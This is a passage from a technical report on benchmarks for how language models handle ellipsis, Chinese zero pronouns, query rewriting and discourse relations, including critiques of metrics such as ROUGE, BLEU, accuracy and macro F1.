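The percentages are less informative, since the models are old and a small change in wording had a large effect. When Testa and colleagues replaced "What the reporter did was" with "The reporter", BERT's score fell by 20 points on a subset of the sentences. The scoring was also strict. After a sentence in which a butcher and a soldier both used a knife, GPT-2 wrote that the soldier cut meat, which counts as wrong because the text says only that he used the knife.

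### Hardt's pairs

Hardt tested all three steps at once with the pairs described earlier, in which one version has an ellipsis and the other spells out the missing words. The pairs cover six sentence structures. The table gives an example of each, and the question is always "Did Sam go hiking?"

| Structure | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | Elena went hiking. Sam did too. | Elena went hiking. But Sam didn't. |
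| Joined clauses | Elena went hiking, and Sam did too. | Elena went hiking, but Sam didn't. |
| Antecedent in a subordinate clause | Because Elena went hiking, Sam did. | Because Elena went hiking, Sam didn't. |
| Ellipsis in a subordinate clause | Elena went hiking after Sam did. | Elena went hiking after Sam didn't. |
| Ellipsis before the antecedent | Because Sam did, Elena went hiking. | Because Sam didn't, Elena went hiking. |
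| Two actions | Elena didn't go hiking but Sam did. Elena went shopping and Sam didn't. | Elena didn't go shopping but Sam did. Elena went hiking and Sam didn't. |

A program generated the sentences from 12 subjects and seven activities. For each structure, Hardt randomly sampled 1,000 examples, 500 with an ellipsis and 500 with the words spelled out, and gave them to five GPT-3 models with the instruction to answer yes or no.

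The two strongest models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, were nearly perfect on separate sentences and joined clauses, with or without ellipsis. On the other four structures, they did far worse on the elliptical versions than on the full ones. When the antecedent or the ellipsis was in a subordinate clause, they got between 48.8% and 85.8% of the elliptical items right, and Hardt describes the last two structures in the table as harder still. The weakest model, Ada, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on both the full and elliptical versions, so its results can't show how hard ellipsis is.

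Nearly all the errors of the two Davinci models were "no" answers to questions whose correct answer was "yes". If half the answers in a structure are "yes", a model that always answers "no" scores 50%, so a score of 48.8% may mean that the model hardly ever recognised that Sam had gone hiking. By the same reasoning, a model at 85.8% missed about 28% of the "yes" items and almost none of the "no" items. The models may have answered "no" whenever the text didn't state the event outright. A builder should therefore report accuracy on "yes" and "no" items separately, because a correct "no" is weak evidence that a model with this tendency understood the ellipsis.

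Hardt reports no human scores. Some of the generated sentences are odd, such as "Elena went hiking after Sam didn't", which might puzzle a human reader too. The test also covers only English and only verb phrase ellipsis.

No one appears to have published a rerun of Hardt's pairs on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results don't show how current systems would do. A rerun would be easy because the examples are public and the scoring is automatic. In the closest recent work, Hwang (2026) compared how ten recent models and 94 people judged whether sentences were grammatical and what they could mean, using five constructions with missing material. The models generally distinguished good sentences from bad ones, but on rarer constructions such as gapping and sluicing they often rejected grammatical sentences and accepted impossible interpretations. Larger models judged grammar better, but neither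 size nor reasoning ability improved their interpretations.

Hwang sees this as support for the view that language models lack language competence, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from grammaticality judgements. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to talk about language as well as to understand it, and a model may reject a gapped sentence yet correctly answer questions about its content. Hardt avoids this problem by asking only what happened.

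### Is the ellipsis itself the difficulty?

Zhang and Bos (2025), in *Is neural semantic parsing good at ellipsis resolution, or isn't it?*, reached a different conclusion from Hardt. They studied semantic parsers, which are models fine-tuned to turn a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, in this case a graph of events, participants and relations. For "Ann likes grapes, and Bea does, too", the graph has to contain a second event of liking grapes. Zhang and Bos found 120 sentences with verb phrase ellipsis in an annotated corpus and corrected their graphs by hand. The scores below are F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the parser's graph matches the corrected one.

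| Parser | Ordinary test sentences | Sentences with ellipsis | Sentences with ellipsis, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 96.3 | 78.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 95.6 | 83.1 | 89.2 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 95.5 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| ByT5, large version | 91.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 |

For the extra training, GPT-4 wrote 600 pairs of elliptical and full sentences. An existing parser produced graphs for the full sentences, and Zhang and Bos used these graphs as the correct answers for the elliptical ones.

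Zhang and Bos read the output of the best parser and found that it had failed to copy the missing material in only three of the 120 cases, so the drop in the middle column doesn't show that the parsers can't handle ellipsis. Most errors were in other parts of the graph: 22% were the wrong discourse relation between clauses, 20% a relation attached in the wrong place, and 16% the wrong order of tense and negation. Elliptical sentences tend to contain the structures that cause these errors. In 71 of the 120, the elliptical part involves a negation, as in "but she didn't". Zhang and Bos conclude that the parsers handle ellipsis well but make mistakes in the surrounding parts of the sentence.

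That explanation doesn't account for Hardt's results, because Hardt's full sentences contain the same negations and subordinate clauses as the elliptical ones, and the Davinci models did much better on the full sentences. The results of the two studies can both be right, since they come from tests of different abilities in different models. Zhang and Bos's parsers had been fine-tuned to produce complete meanings, while Hardt's models had only a one-line instruction. Copying was also easy in the parser test. In 81% of the texts, only one verb phrase could be the antecedent, and in most of the others the most recent one was right. The parsers could therefore do well without choosing between possible antecedents.

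Zhang and Bos didn't score the parsers on full versions of the same 120 sentences. If the parsers had made as many errors on full sentences such as "Ann hoped to succeed, but she didn't succeed" as on the elliptical versions, that would have shown directly that ellipsis wasn't causing the errors. A builder who uses Hardt's pairs can also read the wrong answers by hand.

### Zero pronouns in Chinese

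Zero pronouns are common in Chinese. A speaker asked "Did you see Bill today?" can answer with just the equivalent of "saw", and the listener supplies "I" and "him". No auxiliary marks the omission the way "do" can in English, so a reader has to notice it from the meaning alone.

Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, followed the whole process with five tasks. The model has to:

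1. find every position where a pronoun is missing;
2. decide whether each zero pronoun refers to something in particular, unlike the missing subject of "before entering the room, must take off shoes";
3. decide whether its antecedent comes before it, after it or not in the text at all, as when a speaker leaves out "I";
4. name what it refers to;
5. translate the passage into English with the right pronoun or noun.

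The study tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on 172 documents with 3,607 zero pronouns from the Chinese part of OntoNotes. The translation test used 120 sentences with 269 zero pronouns and three kinds of input: plain text, plain text with a warning that pronouns are missing, and text with the gaps marked. The table shows five of the models, with F1 in the first column and accuracy in the others.

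| Model | Finding the gaps | Naming the referent | Translation, plain | Translation, with warning | Translation, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3 | 25 | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 26 | 44 | 47 | 65 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 38 | 50 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 55 | 79 |

(The text gives the smallest models scores below 1 for finding the gaps, but the results table gives 3.) On plain text, no model translated even half of the zero pronouns correctly. Marking the gaps more than doubled the accuracy of the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In one phone conversation, a speaker reports that someone else misses his uncle. Given the plain text, DeepSeek-R1 translated this as the speaker missing the uncle. With the gaps marked, it identified the right person and wrote "He says he misses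 uncle."

The low scores for naming the referent are harder to accept at face value. DeepSeek-R1 got only 32% on that task, compared with 79% on translation, with gaps marked in both. The two tasks use different items, but the scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. An answer counted only if it belonged to the gold cluster, and models sometimes returned phrases that don't refer to anything. In conversations, many clusters consist almost entirely of pronouns and zero pronouns, so there may be no name to give, whereas a translation can use "I" or "he".

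Models scored even lower on multiple choice, the easiest format to grade, getting between 19% and 25%. Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick names and full noun phrases from the options even when the right answer was a pronoun.

Six of the seven models also labelled nearly every zero pronoun as referring to something in particular. Their F1 was about 70 on zero pronouns that do refer to something in particular and mostly below 10 on those that don't. Averaging the two scores would hide this, so a builder should report them separately.

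Li and colleagues used small versions of the OpenAI models to save money, so the study did not test the strongest models available. They also note that finding zero pronouns and deciding whether they refer to anything is hard even for trained linguists. The first column of the table may therefore partly measure knowledge of the annotators' conventions. The translation scores don't have this weakness, since two bilingual annotators judged the results and agreed well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

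Some studies test how models produce ellipsis instead of how they interpret it. *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (2024) asks models whether a writer of Japanese can leave out a particular subject or object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were close to random on most of the linguistic factors behind that decision. In *A comparative analysis of verb ellipsis generation by large language models*, Naidenova, Bulykina and colleagues (2026) found that models and people use similar strategies when they leave out verbs in Russian texts, but questioned whether existing metrics suit such tasks. A model that omits words naturally may still misread other people's omissions, so each ability needs its own test.

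### Query rewriting

Search engines usually process one question at a time, so a search for "when was the line published", the last question in the earlier conversation about the Radcliffe Line, could return results about any line. Query rewriting turns it into "when was the radcliffe line published". The model has to restore omitted words and replace pronouns and vague descriptions without being told where they are.

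Zhu and colleagues included five English datasets, each with rewrites by people:

| Dataset | Conversations |
|---|---|
| CANARD | Questions and answers about Wikipedia articles |
| QReCC | Questions and answers, with passages to search for |
| GECOR | Restaurant bookings |
| MuDoCo | Requests to a voice assistant, such as making calls |
| InCar | Requests to an assistant in a car |

QReCC is the largest of these datasets, with 13,600 conversations and 80,000 question-answer pairs according to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025). QReCC and CANARD both draw on an older collection of conversations called QuAC, so a good result on one does not independently confirm a good result on the other. GECOR, MuDoCo and InCar are closer to the phone call in this report. In GECOR, for example, a user may answer a question about price with one word, and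 the model has to rewrite that word as a request for a cheap restaurant.

### Why word overlap misleads

Researchers traditionally score a rewrite by comparing its words with those of the human reference. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, in any order. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words and penalises rewrites shorter than the reference. Both come from summarisation and translation, where a system writes most of the text itself, whereas in query rewriting most of the right words are already in the input.

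The reference "when was the radcliffe line published" has six words. A model that copies the user's question, "when was the line published", gets a precision of 5/5, a recall of 5/6 and an F1 of 0.91 without restoring the missing word. The next table compares this copy with other invented answers. Its last column gives the recall of the restored words, which are the words that the reference adds to the user's question (here only "radcliffe").

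| Answer | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | Recall of restored words |
|---|---|---|---|
| when was the radcliffe line published | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| when was the line published | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| when was the durand line published | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| in what year was the radcliffe line made public | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1 |

The Durand Line is the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, so the third answer is about the wrong border. It still scores higher than the last answer, which correctly paraphrases the question. A model that left every query unchanged would score higher than one that paraphrased well.

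BLEU penalizes the unchanged copy more, but this has little to do with meaning. The missing word is in the middle of the question, so the copy shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and the sentence's BLEU score is 0. If the reference were "when was the line published by radcliffe", every word sequence in the copy would match, and the score would be 0.67. In practice, researchers pool the counts over the whole test set, which hides such jumps, but the score still depends on where the missing words are.

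The flaw gets worse when many questions need no rewriting. Suppose 40 of 100 test questions already make sense alone and the other 60 each lack one word, like the question about the line. A program that copies every question scores 1.00 on the 40 and 0.91 on the 60, an average of about 0.95. Builders should therefore publish this program's score next to the model's, and report scores separately for the questions that need rewriting.

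Word overlap is still used in *Orcheo* (2026), a platform for building conversational search systems, which evaluates QReCC rewrites by ROUGE-1 recall and by the similarity between embeddings of the rewrite and the reference. Recall alone has a further weakness, because a model could score 1.00 by pasting in the entire conversation. The similarity score should be lower in that case, but it will probably be high for the Durand Line answer, since two questions that differ in one name usually have similar embeddings.

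### Better ways to score a rewrite

The simplest fix is to count only the restored words, as in the last column of the table. This gives the unchanged copy no credit and requires no new annotation, because a program can find the restored words by comparing the user's question with the reference. Recall should be paired with precision, because otherwise a model can again score well by pasting in everything. However, precision penalises paraphrase. The answer "in what year was the radcliffe line made public" adds six words to the question, only one of which is in the reference, so its precision is 1/6. A model may also restore a different but correct description, such as "the india pakistan border line", and get no credit. Both problems shrink if annotators list acceptable names for each missing item and the program checks only for those.

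Most recent work runs each rewrite through a search engine and scores it by the rank of the passage that annotators marked as relevant. Recall@10 is the share of questions for which that passage is among the first ten results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank, with a failure counted as 0, so ranks of 1 and 4 and one failure give (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.42. "When was the line published" will probably score badly on both measures, and the paraphrase will score well.

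*AdaRewriter* (2025) compares many rewriting systems in this way. One of these, a small fine-tuned model called T5QR, has an MRR of 33.4 out of 100 on QReCC and 11.3 on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that switch topics. Its Recall@10 is 53.8 on QReCC and 22.1 on TopiOCQA. Both scores are more than twice as high on QReCC, and the difference depends on the documents and the search engine as well as on the rewriting.

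Retrieval scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to restoring the user's meaning. Some systems add likely answer words to the query, a technique called expansion. Adding "1947" to the question about the Radcliffe Line could help a search engine find the right page, but it would be a mistake in a rewrite that a person has to read. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) skips the written rewrite and searches directly with the model's internal state. Its baseline is the usual method, in which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes a query of up to 32 tokens. Retrieval is a good measure for building a search system, but it is a poor test of whether a model recovered the omitted words.

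Human-written reference rewrites are not necessarily the best ones. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) reports that a language model's rewrites led to better results than manual ones in systems that search for documents before answering. If so, a model that loses points for departing from the human wording may sometimes have written a more useful question. But the result concerns usefulness for search and doesn't show that the model's rewrites were more faithful to what the user meant.

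This leaves judgement by people or by another model. A judge who sees the conversation and the rewrite can decide whether someone reading only the rewrite would understand the same request. People do this well but slowly. Models are cheap, but Li and colleagues tried one as a judge of translated zero pronouns and rejected it as unreliable, because it found it too hard to decide whether a translation had recovered the omitted pronoun. Newer models may be better judges of English rewrites, which are an easier case. A builder can check this by having two people judge a hundred rewrites, including some unchanged copies and some with the wrong name, and comparing their verdicts with the model's.

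Recent studies of rewriting mostly use small open models. *AdaRewriter* builds on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) trains rewriters from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Phi-4 with 14 billion, scoring them by retrieval. Small models suit a search system, where every question needs a fast rewrite that takes little compute. These results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 restore what a speaker left out. To measure that, a builder would have to run those models on the same conversations and score the restored words.

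## Discourse relations

In the phone call, the customer says, "Yes, but for Saturday instead. She works late on Fridays." The second sentence is complete, but a reader still has to infer that it gives the reason for the first. Tests of discourse relations check whether a model can recognise such links, usually by asking it to choose from a list of labels for the relation between two stretches of text.

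### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with relations between pairs of text spans, called arguments. It has four top-level classes of relation. The examples here are invented, and the words in brackets are connectives that a reader could insert.

| Class | Link between the arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | order in time | We finished the stew. [Then] The waiter brought tea. |
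| Contingency | cause, reason or condition | My sister was tired. [So] We left early. |
| Comparison | difference or contrast | The Lantern seats eighty. [By contrast] The Anchor seats twelve. |
| Expansion | detail, example or further point | The Lantern is popular. [For example] It was full on Friday. |

A model can often identify the class of an explicit relation from its connective. Implicit relations are harder because the reader has to infer the link from the content. One example is "The kitchen closed early. My sister went home." If the sister is the cook, her leaving explains the closure, and "because" fits. If she is a guest who hadn't eaten yet, the closure explains why she left, and "so" fits. The reader needs the earlier text to tell which is meant. Both readings belong to Contingency, however, so a model that confuses cause and effect still answers correctly when the options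 are the four top-level classes. Test builders who care about the difference have to ask which event led to the other.

Fine-tuned systems also struggle with implicit relations. *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs* (Wang and Wu, 2026) compares systems on 1,046 implicit PDTB relations, with the four classes as labels. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 70.4% right, and the paper's own, much smaller model got 73.1%. ChatGPT, with worked examples in its prompt, got 50.2%, but that figure comes from a 2024 study and is weak evidence about current models.

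Wang and Wu also trained their model to explain its answers. They created the training explanations by giving a large language model each pair of arguments with the correct label and asking it why the label applied. Human raters gave a sample of 1,000 explanations an average of 4.53 out of 5, and the researchers had to repair fewer than 100 of the 15,004 explanations by hand. The large model only had to justify labels it was given, so these results don't show that it could have found the labels itself. Anyone who wants to use explanations as evidence of understanding could also ask the model to justify a wrong label. If that justification is just as convincing, the explanations are weak evidence. Short arguments often led to wrong or contradictory explanations, so Wang and Wu added text from the surrounding document.

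### Trees and graphs

PDTB annotators label pairs of arguments separately, whereas rhetorical structure theory (RST) represents a whole text as a single tree. RST annotators split the text into short units, often clauses, and join neighbouring units with a relation such as purpose or elaboration. They then join the resulting blocks in the same way until one tree covers the text.

Segmented discourse representation theory (SDRT) uses a graph, in which a unit can link to several others, adjacent or not. This suits conversation. Li and Carenini reproduce a chat from a board game in which a player asks whether anyone has clay, three others say no, and the first player writes "oh well". The annotators linked that remark to all three refusals.

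Three other frameworks appear in the results below. Enhanced RST (eRST) extends RST, the dependency framework (DEP) links units directly to each other, and ISO is an international standard for annotating relations.

### When a model always gives the same answer

Some relations are much more common than others, which makes raw accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 200 implicit relations: 90 Expansion, 60 Contingency, 30 Comparison and 20 Temporal. The table compares three systems that ignore the text. Macro F1 is the average of the four classes' F1 scores, weighted equally.

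| System | Correct answers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Expansion" | 90 | 45% | 15.5 |
| Always answers "Temporal" | 20 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Guesses at random | 50 on average | 25% | about 23 |

With four classes, a random guesser is right 25% of the time however common each class is. A system that always gives the same answer has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the examples, which can be far above or below 25%. Its macro F1, the average of the four classes' F1 scores, can never exceed 25. For example, always answering "Expansion" gives that class a recall of 100% and a precision of 45%, so its F1 is 62. The other three classes get 0, so the macro F1 is 15.5. ChatGPT's macro F1 in Wang and Wu's comparison was 44.1, so it must have used more than one label correctly.

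Zhu and colleagues observed this collapse. Their models tended to choose the same class for every PDTB item, though the class differed between models. The three smallest all scored exactly 10.04%, most likely because they always picked the same rare class, which made up about a tenth of the items. Their score is below chance, but it doesn't mean that they understood the relations less well than a random guesser would.

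The same problem arises with longer lists of labels. In the training data for a 2025 competition with 17 labels, "conjunction" accounts for 17.5% of the examples and "alternation" for 0.7%, according to *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025). Always answering "conjunction" would score about three times as high as random guessing, which would score 5.9%. A test builder can check whether a model has collapsed onto a few labels by counting how often it chose each one, and should publish the score from always choosing the most common label next to the model's.

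### DISRPT 2025

The competition was the fourth edition of DISRPT, a shared task on discourse analysis. As Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) describe in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*, it covered 39 datasets in 16 languages and six frameworks. All but one of the datasets have relation labels. In 2023 the datasets had 191 different labels, with almost no overlap between frameworks, so a system could not easily learn from several frameworks at once. For 2025 the organisers merged the labels into 17:

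- causal, explanation, purpose, condition
- contrast, concession, alternation
- elaboration, reformulation, conjunction, comment
- temporal, frame, mode, organization
- attribution, query

Each team had to use a single model, with at most 4 billion parameters, for all the datasets. This rule created a risk of leakage because the PDTB and the best-known RST corpus contain some of the same newspaper articles, so a model trained on both could have seen a PDTB test article during training, with RST labels. Braud and colleagues therefore redrew the split so that no test article from one corpus appears in the other's training set. Anyone who combines corpora should check for shared documents.

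DeDisCo, from Georgetown University, won the relation task with an average accuracy of 71.2%. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025, *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*) started from Qwen3-4B, an open model that slightly exceeds the size limit, and removed one of its layers. They then fine-tuned all the remaining weights. Each prompt contained the two units, the surrounding sentences, the language, the framework, the name of the corpus and the 17 labels. The team included organisers and annotators of the competition, but other organisers reproduced its results independently.

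DISRPT mixes explicit relations, as in "I bought it because it was funny", with implicit ones, as in "I'm so not hungry right now, it's hard for me to think about food." The proportions differ between corpora. DeDisCo got 96.7% on a Thai corpus where explicit connectives are common and only 12 of the 17 labels occur. It got 52.7% on a small Czech corpus with all 17 labels, often defaulting to "conjunction". An average over such corpora partly reflects how many relations have a connective, so a builder should score explicit and implicit relations separately.

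The prompt also includes the direction of the relation, taken from the annotators. For a causal relation, this shows whether the first unit is the cause or the result. When Ju and colleagues removed the direction, accuracy fell by more than 4 points on 32 of the 38 corpora and by more than 10 points on 12 of them. Software that analyses a new document doesn't have this information and also has to find the pairs of units itself, so DeDisCo's 71% is the score for the labelling step alone, with the direction given.

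Removing the surrounding sentences usually lowered DeDisCo's score by about 3 points, but by 15 or more on a German, a Polish and a Nigerian Pidgin corpus. It did better without them on one Turkish and one Italian corpus. Most of these relations can apparently be labelled from the two units alone, so a test of wider context would have to select the items where the extra sentences change the answer.

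### BeDiscovER

Li and Carenini's benchmark, BeDiscovER, combines 52 datasets in five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | label the function of "just" or "otherwise" in a passage | 533 |
| Temporal reasoning | say how two events are related in time, or calculate with dates | 4,865 |
| Discourse relations | choose one of the 17 DISRPT labels | 8,757 |
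| Sentence ordering | put shuffled sentences back in order | 5,422 |
| Dialogue parsing | link each new remark to earlier ones and label the links | 6,449 |

Li and Carenini tested models that can write out a chain of reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on its output, GPT-5-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. They ran GPT-5-mini with low and high reasoning effort and Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on and off. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-72B without such reasoning. They used only prompting with every model, and the main results are averages of three runs. GPT-5-mini was the small version of OpenAI's 2025 model, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best prompted models can do at the end of 2026.

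### How much the labels need explaining

For the discourse markers, Li and Carenini wrote prompts with three amounts of description. The first gave only the names of the labels, the second added a one-sentence definition of each, and the third also added an example. The descriptions matter because few people would guess what the labels for "otherwise" mean from their names. In "Book now. Otherwise, the table will go," the second sentence is an undesirable outcome that the first would prevent, and the dataset calls this "argumentation". In "You could try the Lantern. Otherwise, there's the Anchor," the word introduces another option, which the dataset calls "enumeration". The other two labels are "consequence" and "exception". The table gives accuracy on "otherwise" in percent.

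| Model | Names only | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 35.5 | 43.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 34.3 | 49.3 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 | 21.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.9 | 21.2 | 16.2 |

GPT-5-mini's score doubled when the prompt included label descriptions, although the passages were the same, so much of its difficulty came from the labels. The smallest model got worse as the prompt grew longer. Earlier researchers had avoided labels by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to paraphrases of "otherwise", such as "because if not". GPT-Neo, an old model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 56 this way, well above GPT-5-mini's score with label names alone. On "just", whose label names are easier to understand, descriptions raised GPT-5-mini's score by only 4 to 6 points.

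Li and Carenini varied the descriptions only for these markers. Their prompt for the 17 DISRPT relations lists the names without definitions, although the annotators' rules determine how "causal" differs from "explanation", or "comment" from "elaboration". The scores for relations may therefore understate how well a prompted model could do if given a page of guidelines.

### Prompted models on discourse relations

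The next table compares GPT-5-mini, set to high reasoning effort, with DeDisCo. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Framework | GPT-5-mini | DeDisCo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO (one Polish corpus) | 56.8 | 72.0 | 15.2 |
| Dependency | 51.2 | 77.2 | 26.0 |
| PDTB | 47.4 | 79.0 | 31.6 |
| RST | 46.6 | 64.9 | 18.3 |
| SDRT | 37.9 | 83.0 | 45.1 |
| eRST | 36.0 | 71.8 | 35.8 |

The average gap between GPT-5-mini and DeDisCo is about 29 points. Li and Carenini give a gap of about 20, but for all their reasoning models. GPT-5-mini had the same gold direction in its prompt as DeDisCo, so that does not explain the gap. Both systems confuse "elaboration" with "conjunction" and use "elaboration" too often.

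GPT-5-mini scored 50.8% on one eRST corpus, GUM, but only 25.1% on the other, GENTLE. Li and Carenini suggest that eRST scores are low because the framework is new and rarely appears in training data, but that can't fully explain the gap between the two corpora. GENTLE contains unusual kinds of text, such as poetry and legal documents, but these don't explain the gap either, because the model scored 47.4% and 47.7% on the PDTB-style annotations of the same two corpora. The cause probably lies in how the eRST labels were applied to GENTLE, though confirming this would require reading the errors.

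Fine-tuning generally helps less when there is little training data. In English, with over 133,000 training examples, the fine-tuned DeDisCo outscores GPT-5-mini by 31 points. Its lead is 13 points in Czech, with 978 examples, and 8 in Basque, with 2,533. Italian is an exception, with a 31-point lead from only 944 examples.

### Sentence ordering and dialogue parsing

Prompted models do better at restoring the order of shuffled sentences. For each dataset, the table shows the share of texts that the best prompted model and the best trained model each put in exactly the original order.

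| Texts | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| NeurIPS abstracts | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| arXiv abstracts | 55.0 | 62.6 |
| Computational linguistics abstracts | 66.3 | 73.9 |
| Short everyday stories | 77.1 | 89.1 |
| NSF abstracts | 17.8 | 30.6 |
| Stories written for photos | 36.4 | 55.6 |

The prompted models come within 8 points on four of the seven datasets. They may have seen some of the abstracts in pretraining, which could let them rely partly on memory. Long texts remain difficult, and GPT-5-mini never fully restored a text of more than 17 sentences.

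Sentence-ordering tests need no annotators because a text's original order serves as the answer, but other orders can be just as good. In one of the benchmark's stories, Tom lends a friend his phone, and the friend keeps using it and drains the battery. In the original, Tom then gets the phone back, and it dies shortly afterwards. An order in which the phone dies before Tom gets it back makes equal sense, but a model that gives this order scores 0 for an exact match and 60% for sentences in the right position. Benchmark builders can find such cases by asking a few people to order the sentences and dropping the texts on which they disagree.

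Dialogue parsing has two F1 scores. The link score counts a link as correct if it joins the right remarks, and the full score also requires the right label. The trained system is the best one for each corpus.

| Corpus | Links, GPT-5-mini | Links, trained | Full, GPT-5-mini | Full, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, board-game chat | 66.0 | 77.5 | 38.8 | 60.7 |
| Molweni, Ubuntu help chat | 58.4 | 83.4 | 30.2 | 60.0 |
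| MSDC, building in Minecraft | 66.4 | 88.3 | 31.9 | 79.5 |

Dividing the full score by the link score gives the share of correct links that also have the right label. This share is 59%, 52% and 48% for GPT-5-mini, and 78%, 72% and 90% for the trained systems. GPT-5-mini finds most of the links that people marked but mislabels about half of those it finds. Its link scores may also overstate its ability to find links, because many remarks respond to the one before. Scoring a program that links every remark to the previous one would show how much of the link score comes from this pattern.

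In these tests the model builds the structure one remark at a time and sees its own earlier links, so a mistake can affect later decisions. Li and Carenini tested the effect of such mistakes by supplying the gold structure at each step. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on STAC and Molweni, but its full score on MSDC rose from 31.9 to 46.3, so their description of the improvement as modest does not fit MSDC.

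### Reasoning effort

More reasoning helped most with calculation. On questions about dates and durations, the largest Qwen3 model got 22% right with thinking mode off and 82% with it on. On discourse relations, raising GPT-5-mini's effort from low to high added 2 to 10 points, depending on the framework. When models had to put the sentences of NSF abstracts in order, more reasoning increased the average output from 310 to 3,625 tokens, but the share of perfectly ordered texts rose only from 15.8% to 17.8%.

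Thinking mode sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters labelled 22.7% of the Czech relations correctly without it and 11.3% with it. Li and Carenini limited Qwen3's replies to 4,096 tokens, and the thinking output on Czech averaged more than 1,500 tokens, so some replies may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. Counting the unfinished replies would help show whether the reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

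### Correlations between the tasks

Li and Carenini also checked whether models that do well on one task do well on the others. For each pair of tasks, they correlated the scores of seven reasoning systems and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.98. They then listed the kinds of knowledge each task requires and measured the overlap between lists. Sentence ordering, for example, needs logic, rhetoric and common sense. Dialogue parsing needs rhetoric, common sense, temporal knowledge and word meaning. The two lists share two of five items, for an overlap of 0.4. Pairs of tasks with more overlap tended to have more strongly correlated scores (r = 0.58).

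These correlations are weak evidence that the tasks measure a common skill in understanding discourse. The seven systems range from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion, and large models beat small ones at almost everything. GPT-5-mini appears twice, at two levels of effort. Sentence ordering and dialogue parsing have the highest correlation, 0.98, despite their moderate overlap. Li and Carenini suggest that both depend on the structure of a whole document. To separate that from general ability, they would need scores on an unrelated test and a larger set of models of similar size.

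### Testing whether the answers are consistent

A model can choose the right label for a discourse relation without understanding what the label implies. In 2024, Miao and colleagues introduced discursive Socratic questioning, which uses questions to test whether a model's understanding of a relation is faithful. Wang and Wu cite that work as evidence that language models have limited faithfulness on this task.

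A builder can apply the general idea to the phone call by asking several questions about one relation:

1. Is the sister's late shift the reason for the change of day? (Yes)
2. Is the change of day a result of the sister's late shift? (Yes)
3. Is the change of day the reason for the sister's late shift? (No)

A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the three questions right. If a point requires all three correct answers, that model scores zero, and random guessing succeeds one time in eight. The third question also checks the direction of the relation, which DISRPT systems are given. Consistency should have its own score, because a model that answers "no", "no" and "yes" is consistent but has the direction wrong.

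### How well annotators agree

Human annotators also disagree about discourse relations, which limits how high a meaningful score can be. Li and Carenini collected the agreement figures that each corpus's creators reported, mostly as kappa. The lowest is 0.31, for one English RST corpus, and several corpora have values above 0.9. The table lists some of these values beside the accuracy of GPT-5-mini and the accuracy that Ju and colleagues report for DeDisCo.

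| Corpus | Kappa | DeDisCo | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English GENTLE, eRST | above 0.9 | 67.1% | 25.1% |
| English GUM, eRST | 0.9 | 73.5% | 50.8% |
| Thai, PDTB | 0.84 | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| German, RST | 0.74–0.91 | 67.0% | 46.5% |
| Basque, RST | 0.56 | 54.6% | 42.5% |
| Czech, RST | 0.41–0.66 | 52.7% | 43.2% |

Kappa can't be compared directly with accuracy, because it is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The STAC corpus has a kappa of 0.58 for relations. If two annotators would agree by chance on 15% of the pairs, they actually agreed on 0.15 + 0.58 × 0.85, or about 64%. DeDisCo scored higher on STAC, at 75.8%. A fine-tuned system can do this because it learns the annotators' habits, including choices that another careful annotator would dispute. A prompted model can't learn them, so on a corpus with low agreement it loses points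 for reasonable answers.

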